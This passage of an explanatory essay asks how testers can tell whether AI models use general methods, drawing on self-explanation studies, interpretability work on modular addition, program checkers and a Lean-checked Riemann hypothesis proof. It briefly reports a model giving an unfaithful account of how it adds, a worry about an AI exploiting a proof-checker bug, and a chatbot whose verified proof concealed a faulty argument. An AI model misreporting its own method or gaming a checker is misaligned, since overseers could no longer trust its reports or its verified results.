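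An explanation may be helpful even if the model has no special access to its own workings. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. For Anthropic's models, the gain was 30 per cent with their own explanations and 28 per cent with another model's. About nine-tenths of the gain was therefore available from a model that had no information about the first except its answer. Different models may reason alike about heart disease, so the borrowed explanations could often be true of both. But most of the gain can't count as evidence that a model was reporting on itself.

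These results apply to yes-or-no questions, mostly about people described by a short list of facts, and to models with no obvious reason to hide how they decide. The gain ranged from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes.

Human predictors seem to benefit less from explanations, and may not realise how little they have gained. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on general knowledge questions. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new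 question. Hong and Roth also describe people who changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer.

Prediction can't settle every case either. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying would predict the correct answer to every two-digit sum, and those predictions would match the model's answers as long as it made no mistakes. To show from the model's behaviour that the explanation is false, a tester would need sums on which carrying and the traced method give different answers, and would have to know or guess the traced method to choose them.

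### Do people describe their own methods any better?

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, are often mistaken when they explain their own behaviour. If they are right, a person's explanation may be sincere and sensible but still not describe what happened.

The German second graders used a shortcut for 27 + 8 − 8 before they reported it. Until then, they described the ordinary method, much as the model did for 36 + 59 while using a different one.

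People can also leave out much of a rule they are using when they describe it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned from examples which objects counted as "wudsy", an invented word. When asked for their rules, they generally gave descriptions much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying. Such descriptions are incomplete rather than false, but they would be little help in predicting a person's next answer.

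Some evidence suggests that the ability to state a rule and the ability to use it are more closely linked in people than in models. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested people and models on text games with hidden rules, and compared how well they could state the rules with how efficiently they played. The rank correlation between the two was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. These figures compare overall scores, so they do not show whether any particular explanation was faithful.

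The German children also had an advantage over the model, because they could soon explain the method they were already using. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights do not change during a conversation, and doing more sums in one would not teach it how it adds.

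## What does looking inside the system add?

Two systems can give the same answers on a test by different methods, and those methods may give different answers to questions outside the test. Inspecting a system's mechanism can sometimes reveal which method it uses. Researchers have done this in detail for a few tiny networks, but only partly for large language models, such as one that added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

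### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have listed all the conversations, up to a fixed length, in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any test of conversation within that length just by searching the list. Block concluded that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because it also matters how the behaviour comes about.

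One reply is that no such list could exist. If any of ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that converses well must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block accepted that nobody could build the machine, but thought an imaginary case could still show that behaving intelligently differs from being intelligent.

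The opposing view is that understanding is just reliable ability, so a system that could answer every question of a kind, however unusual the circumstances, would fully understand that kind of question. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reports that many philosophers now tie understanding to ability, though Freeborn's own version excludes rote memory. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, take a middle position, arguing that whether a network has a concept depends on what it does and why, but not on whether it stores symbols or lists of numbers.

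A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute. Even if ability is all that matters, a general ability covers cases that nobody has tried, and the system's mechanism can be evidence of how it would handle them. Looking inside is especially useful for problem classes so small that a table could hold every answer.

### A network that adds on a circle

Addition modulo 113 is one of these small classes. The numbers run from 0 to 112, and when a sum reaches 113 or more, we subtract 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a network could store all the answers.

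In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the other 8,939. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the test pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

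To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. The network places the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. It represents each position by a cosine and a sine, then combines the positions of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

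sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These give the position of the sum. The network then scores each possible answer c by how closely its position matches:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1. Every other answer scores less, but with a single circle the best wrong answer would still score 0.998. The network uses five circles with different spacings (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores, which widens the gap. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

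Much of the evidence for this account consists of patterns. For example, the formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons (units that each add up their inputs and pass on a result) respond mainly to one of the five spacings. Such patterns could be by-products that play no part in producing the answers, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the mechanism. The network was reduced to guessing when they removed the five waves from its scores, but its predictions improved slightly when they removed everything except those waves. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that carried the five cosines and sines, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

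A tester could have checked all 12,769 pairs without inspecting the network, but a network that had memorized every answer would also have got a perfect score. The inspection showed that the answers came from one calculation that works for every pair. It also showed that this method is general only for these pairs, because the network has a separate input for each number from 0 to 112 and so can't add 113 to anything.

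Nanda and colleagues then used the five waves to follow the network through training. For about the first 1,400 passes, it memorized the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers to those pairs depended increasingly on the waves, while its predictions for the other pairs hardly improved. Accuracy on the other pairs jumped only afterwards, as the memorized answers faded. A black-box test at pass 9,000 would have suggested that the network had failed to generalize, although most of the general method was already in place.

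The networks learned the method only when training included weight decay or something similar. Weight decay steadily pushes weights towards smaller values, which favours one compact calculation over thousands of stored answers.

### Do similar networks use the same method?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a method other than adding angles. They named the angle-adding method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

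The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the halfway points for 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both lie on the line from the centre towards 3. The halfway point for 7 + 11, which also makes 6 on a clock, lies on the same line extended towards 9. Each line through the centre therefore corresponds to one answer, and the network finds the answer from the line the point falls on.

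This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, even though their sums are different. The formulas for the scores show the effect:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but some are close. The networks use several circles, which compensates for this because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. One Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. The complete network got every pair right.

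The networks differed mainly in attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much it draws on each token. Networks with ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and those with fixed attention towards the Pizza. In one network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy, so no test of their answers alone could have separated them. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of deeper networks.

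In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. They examined whole groups of neurons at once, including those in two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one supposedly a Clock and the other a Pizza. Both had the filled disc of halfway points that the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that both kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally.

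Their work builds on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which compares the shared method to identifying a number from its remainders. For instance, a number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. Each circle similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave only one.

The disagreement shows that having every weight of a very small network is not enough to make its method obvious, even when its answers are not in doubt. The method can also be obscured by the choice of mathematical tool. Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed to need waves of every frequency, which suggested that networks used a less orderly method for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the disorder came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. Modulo 113, every number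 except 0 is a power of 3, so two such numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3^2 × 3^3, or 3^5. Reordering the numbers by exponent revealed a few clean waves again. A failure to find a general method inside a network is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Is the information used?

A related difficulty is that a network can contain information without using it. Freeborn describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues dealt with this in 2023, using a network trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given the board or the rules. They trained a second, small network, called a probe, to identify from the first network's activity which squares were black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about only 2 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, so the first network must have learned something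 about the board.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity until the probe's output showed a different position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the altered position, even though its input moves had not changed. This worked even for positions that cannot occur in a real game, which memorized games would not explain.

Lovering and Pavlick ran a similar check on networks that recognized 18 kinds of pattern, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge. They could remove the trace of one feature, such as a horizontal layout, and still read the others from the network's activity. Removing a feature should also have stopped the networks from naming patterns that depended on it, but it didn't. Their tool removed only the most obvious trace of each feature, so the networks may have used what was left. It is also unclear whether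 Qwen3.5-27B, whose activity grouped coloured-grid puzzles by operation, uses that grouping to solve them.

### Many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and researchers have found less order inside them than in the modulo-113 network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, as they answered short problems such as 226 − 68 without showing their working. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer shifted. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

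Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, these include the right answer, 158, but also many wrong ones. A second rule that favoured numbers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could narrow these down to one. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this sort. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized answers.

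The conclusion fits the mistakes that language models have made on larger numbers, since a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions. But the rules may be more connected than the word "bag" suggests. Individual neurons in the modulo-113 network also follow simple patterns, and they form a general method only in combination. The study also matched neurons to rules fairly loosely, counting a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule predicted. It covers only numbers up to about a thousand and models from 2024 or earlier. A newer model that writes out each column of a long sum could follow a general method in its written steps while using partial rules to work out each one.

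Models also vary in how they combine two facts. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models tasks with an unstated middle step, such as giving the birth year of a film's director. For *Cape Fear*, the middle step is Martin Scorsese and the answer is 1942. They converted a small Llama 3 model's activity at each layer into the words it most resembled, to see whether the middle step appeared before the answer.

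When the model had to translate the opposite of a word into Spanish, the opposite usually appeared inside the model before the translation. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the tool found no trace of the director, even when the year was right. Tasks with a visible middle step were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy. The researchers could not tell whether the model had gone straight from film to year, perhaps using a stored association, or had taken the middle step in a form the tool could not read.

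### Der, die and das

Grammar allows a similar test, because a language model can choose the right word either by applying a rule or by remembering which words go together. German has six singular words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks the noun's role in the sentence. *Der* is used for a masculine subject and for a feminine noun in the genitive, the case that shows possession.

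In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) used this overlap to study six language models. They calculated what change to a model's weights would make it prefer a different article in one grammatical setting, applied a small version of that change, and measured the effect in other settings. If the model stored a rule about gender and case, the change should affect only that setting or grammatically related ones. If it stored links between particular words and contexts, the change might also affect unrelated settings that use the same article.

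The results were mixed, but the changes clearly spread beyond their targets. In one test on a model called GermanBERT, the researchers made *die* more likely in place of *der* for feminine nouns in the genitive. The probability of *die* rose by 1.85 percentage points there, but also by 0.66 points for masculine subjects, which differ in gender and case and share only the word *der*. In sentences without articles, it rose by 0.18 points. Changes that swapped the same two articles also affected many of the same weights. The most similar pairs of these changes shared, on average, more than 75 per cent of their 1,000 most affected weights, compared with 39 per cent when the articles were different.

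Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. But a model that worked out gender and case by a strict rule would still need a final step to turn the result into a word. If all uses of *der* shared that step, changing it would affect them all, and the weights would overlap. The findings are therefore clearer evidence against a separate mechanism for each setting than against a rule. Changes also spread less in the largest model, which has about 3 billion weights, than in the others, so models much larger than that may behave differently.

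### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also make good predictions without using the law that a scientist would use to explain them. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this with a model that predicted the paths of planets well. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, and the paths follow from the forces. They trained the model a little further to predict the forces, which should have been easy if it already relied on the law. The forces it predicted did not match Newton's law.

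This test uses what the model learns next as evidence of its mechanism, as did the experiment that tried to distinguish doubling first from adding first. The result is good evidence that the model had not organized its predictions around Newton's law, but not that it lacked a general method for orbits. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knew only Kepler's laws could predict an orbit accurately without being able to calculate a force. Not knowing Newton's law would matter most in situations unlike the training examples, such as a spacecraft firing its engine, where Kepler's laws are not enough.

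### How far inspection reaches

In the best cases, researchers can use their knowledge of a mechanism to guarantee a minimum level of performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved such a minimum for the accuracy of tiny transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. Trying every input would also prove this, but the number of inputs grows quickly, and four numbers below 64 already form nearly 17 million. Knowing how the network compares numbers lets researchers cover many inputs in one step, which makes the proof much shorter. If they understand part of the mechanism only roughly, the guarantee is weaker, because the proof has to allow for the worst that part could do.

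Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one layer that did a single task, and they expected larger models to require automated methods. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team has shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. It has found translating a model's internal activity into text more practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

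A partial account of a system's mechanism can still help a tester choose which instances to try. For example, a tester who learns that a model looks only one column ahead for carries can choose sums whose middle digits add up to 9. Any failure on those sums is evidence even if the account of the mechanism later turns out to be incomplete.

### Can understanding come in fragments?

Most of these systems are neither lookup tables nor clean general methods. Freeborn argues that they can still have real, though fragmented, understanding. On this account, a system understands something about its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the subject through fixed conventions, and lets the system predict well without relying on memorized cases.

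Freeborn uses compression to separate regularities from memorized cases. If L(D) is the length of a full list of the data, a rule H captures some structure in the data when

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

The left side is the length of the rule plus whatever the rule leaves unexplained. The method for adding modulo 113 takes a few lines and leaves nothing unexplained, whereas a table needs 12,769 entries. On this account, Block's machine would understand nothing, however well it talked, because its list grows with every conversation it covers. Compression alone is not enough, since a shortcut can also be brief. The system must also keep predicting well when irrelevant details change.

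By this standard, understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn trained a network on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of Mars, using only dates and positions in the sky, and it learned some real regularities but not the orbit. A second network, built on the assumption that planets move in ellipses, estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) as 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn also places language models' arithmetic between memory and full understanding, because their partial rules describe real patterns that hold only within limits.

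Freeborn suggests that such patchworks are common because training improves a network in small steps and puts little pressure on it to reorganize once its errors are rare. Patchworks would explain why the same system can do impressive work and then fail at something easy. The modulo-113 network was an exception, because weight decay kept pushing it towards a simpler solution and a simple rule existed for its task. People's everyday skills may be fragmented as well, since someone who can catch a ball on Earth would probably miss it on the Moon.

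One objection is that this account can give too much credit to a system with a rare but serious fault. The short-carry adder has a compact rule and stays accurate under almost any change to the numbers, so by this account it would seem to understand addition very well, yet it gets nearly all of the accountant's budgets wrong. Freeborn accepts that which changes a system should withstand depends on the tester's interests. How well the adder understands addition would then depend on whether the tester had thought of long carries. Freeborn could reply that the adder understands short carries but not long ones. That is true, but a tester could say so only after finding the fault.

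## Can a written program or a proof settle the question?

A written method is easier to judge than the system that wrote it. If a language model writes a program for addition, other people can read the program, run it, and try to prove that it always works, without trusting the model or knowing how it came up with the program. A proof can settle whether the program is a general method, which no number of right answers could do. But the proof applies only to the program, and the model may add in some other way when someone asks it for a sum.

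### Proving that column addition always works

A proof needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. For addition, the program must output the sum of any two whole numbers it is given.

In words, the program is:

1. Put zeros in front of the shorter number until both have the same length. Start at the units column with a carry of 0.
2. Add the two digits in the column and the carry.
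3. If the total is below 10, write it down and set the carry to 0. Otherwise, write down the total minus 10 and set the carry to 1.
4. Move one column to the left and repeat from step 2. After the last column, write the carry in front.

The proof follows what the program has done so far. After k columns, let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs, S the number formed by the k digits already written, and c the carry. The claim is that

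A + B = S + c × 10^k

For 36 + 59, the claim after one column is 6 + 9 = 5 + 1 × 10, and after two columns it is 36 + 59 = 95 + 0 × 100.

To prove the claim for every number of columns, we use induction. We show that it is true at the start, and that if it is true after some number of columns, it is still true after one more. At the start, A, B, S and c are all 0, so the claim is true. Now suppose it is true after k columns and the next two digits are a and b. These digits add (a + b) × 10^k to the left side, which becomes

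S + (a + b + c) × 10^k

The total a + b + c is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so step 3 always writes a single digit s and sets a new carry d for which a + b + c = s + 10d. The left side is therefore equal to

S + s × 10^k + d × 10^(k + 1)

The first two terms add up to the number now written down, and the last is the new carry in its proper place, so the claim is true after k + 1 columns. After the last column, the program writes the carry in front, and the result is the full sum.

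These few lines add numbers of any length. A black-box test could prove this only by assuming a limit on the adder's number of states, but someone who can read the program doesn't have to assume anything about its states.

An attempt to prove the short-carry adder correct would fail where it must show that each column's total equals the digit written plus 10 times the carry. In 1,555,555 + 1,444,445, the fifth column that should pass on the carry totals 10, but the adder writes 0 and carries nothing. Random sums seldom reveal this fault, but an attempted proof exposes it even if nobody suspects that long carries are a problem. Running a program on samples, as Beger and colleagues did with programs for coloured grids, can miss such faults, just as testing any other black box can.

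People make mistakes in proofs too, especially long ones. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians generally leave it to a computer. Lean is a programming language in which people can write such proofs. One example on its website is a two-line proof by induction that the factorial of every whole number is greater than zero.

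### Checking one answer at a time

A program may be too complicated for anyone to prove correct, and a neural network has no readable program. It may still be possible to check each answer. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) helped turn this idea into a theory of program checkers. A checker judges whether a program's output is correct for one input, and it may run the program on related inputs to find out. The user gets a guarantee about that output, with a known chance of error, but learns little about other inputs.

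In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of this kind for checking the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a program has multiplied two n-by-n matrices A and B and produced C. The tester tosses a coin n times and records the results as a list r of ones and zeros. The tester multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. For n = 1,000, the test takes about 3 million multiplications of single numbers, whereas multiplying the matrices again by the ordinary method takes a billion.

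For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program's answer C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C times r is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. The test also catches it with r = (1, 1), but not with (1, 0) or (0, 0).

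A wrong product passes a round at most half the time. Suppose an entry in C is wrong, and every coin is fixed except the one for that entry's column. Switching that coin changes the difference between the two results in that entry's row by the size of the error. The difference can't be zero both before and after the switch, so the check catches the error for at least one of the coin's two outcomes. After 20 rounds with new coin tosses, a wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing them all.

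The rule of three limits only the average error rate, while Freivalds' limit applies to every wrong product, however rare the fault that caused it, because the tester randomizes the check rather than the choice of question. But passing the check doesn't show that the program has a general method, since a program that fails on most matrices would still pass whenever its answer happened to be right.

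Checkers can also contain mistakes. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) describes how researchers used formal methods to examine checkers from LEDA, a commercial software system, and found a fault in one.

### Models that prove their answers

A student who knows that a language model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests still doesn't know whether its answer to a particular homework problem is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to convince a verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier is a fairly simple program that people write and prove reliable. It can query the model several times before accepting or rejecting the answer.

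The verifier must meet two conditions for every input. First, some honest prover can always convince it of the right answer. Second, no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a wrong answer with probability above a small limit s. The condition on the model is weaker, because a trained model will sometimes fail. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if it gives an answer and convinces the verifier on at least a fraction β of inputs from some distribution. Its answers are then right at least β − s of the time. With β = 0.95 and s = 0.01, for example, at least 94 per cent are right.

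The user also learns which answers to distrust, because the verifier will almost certainly reject a wrong one. It may reject some right answers too, if the model can't prove them.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. The proof can be short. For example, 12 divides both 36 and 60, and 12 = 2 × 36 − 60. Any number that divides both 36 and 60 must therefore also divide 12, so no common divisor is larger than 12. A verifier can check this without searching for divisors.

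*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes two ways to train such a model. The model can imitate records of successful exchanges with the verifier, or it can practise with the verifier and get a reward when it succeeds. The paper classes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now widely use to train language models, as a version of the second method.

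Training a model with a verifier may make it right more often, but an answer given to a user is guaranteed only if a verifier checks that answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers, which could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand, but which may have weaknesses of their own. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier who may make mistakes, and sets separate limits on accepting a false answer and failing to confirm a true one.

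### A proof about infinitely many zeros

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. A zero is a point where the function's value is 0. Mathematicians already understand one set of zeros, called the trivial ones. According to the hypothesis, all the others lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). There are infinitely many of these non-trivial zeros, so checking them one by one can't prove the hypothesis, just as testing sums can't prove that an adder always works.

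Formally checking even some of the zeros is a huge task. In November 2026, a project used Lean to confirm the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 10^8, which covers about 250 million zeros. The project is 240 million lines long, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, according to its description, quoted on Mathstodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). Building it took over 240,000 hours of processor time. The result does not show whether the next zero above that height is on the critical line.

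On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof for all the zeros, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge explained the lack of a paper by saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

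The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities had checked four things:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it over a year earlier, so nobody had written it to suit this proof.
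- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel, the small program that every Lean proof must satisfy, accepted it, and so did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

The other checkers mattered because AI models had become good at finding bugs in software, including Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries in 2026 and a worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Con-leche, a checker Breitner had just built, accepted this proof. The checker itself has a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

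The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof further and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same statements and that six checkers accept it.

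Checking the proof took far less work than finding it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker checked the original in under 28 minutes. None of these checks required anyone to trust Claude, know how it works, or choose which zeros to test.

The proof is also evidence about Claude, though less direct. Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. But Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

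### Does such a proof explain anything?

When a child gives a good explanation of carrying, the teacher learns that the method works, and a classmate can learn how to carry. Mathematicians were soon confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they had not learned why from the 17 million lines.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof about fluid flow comes first, and the Riemann proof last. Tao expects it to take some time to digest, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask a human author for help. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". Aaronson thought distilling the proof's ideas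 would take years.

Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long by 22 November and still incomplete. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. A number theorist can use it to follow part of the argument but must rely on the Lean code for the rest. A shorter proof is not necessarily easier to read. Sernau and colleagues also posted an edition meant to be readable, which is about four times as long as the compact one.

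Mathematicians were arguing about this before the Riemann proof appeared. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view that proofs have served as a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and are a worse proxy when machines can produce them without that understanding. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026, arguing that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known.

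These objections are to treating a proof as the end of the work, and they give no reason to doubt a formal proof. A readable argument can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in the draft using AI models.

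### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its formal specification, or that a theorem holds as formally stated. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but does not require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this specification, and a computer could check the proof.

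*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a mathematical example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that allows zero looks right but is false, because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass every check.

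OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its October papers. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Long specifications are also hard to check. Anyone can judge the specification for addition, but the formal statement of one famous classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

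A formal proof also doesn't show that an explanation given with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement, that x^3 − x^2 − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the formula as (x − 1)(x + 1)^2, which is −1 when x is 0, although the original formula gives 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)^2(x + 1), and Lean accepted its proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have believed the faulty argument.

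Most everyday tasks have no complete specification. Nobody can state exactly what makes a translation good or advice kind, so nobody can prove that a program always translates well or gives kind advice. People can specify parts of such tasks, for instance that a summary must have fewer than 200 words, but a useless summary could meet that requirement.

### Writing a method and using it

A correct program shows that a system can produce a general method, but not that it uses the method when it answers directly. The models Lawsen tested could nearly always write a program for the Tower of Hanoi, although models in the original experiment made wrong moves when they worked through the puzzle themselves. A model may also have copied a famous program from its training text. The program would still be general, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could work out a method for a new problem.

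Researchers can occasionally prove something about a trained network itself. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports proofs that 23 small trained components answer one narrow kind of question correctly at every size, provided they receive the right input. For large language models, it is more practical to have the model run a proven program than to have it calculate the answer itself. The proof then covers the calculation, but the model still has to choose the right program and give it the right numbers. If the model wrongly enters a subtraction for Oliver's five small kiwis, even a perfect calculator will return 185 instead of 190.
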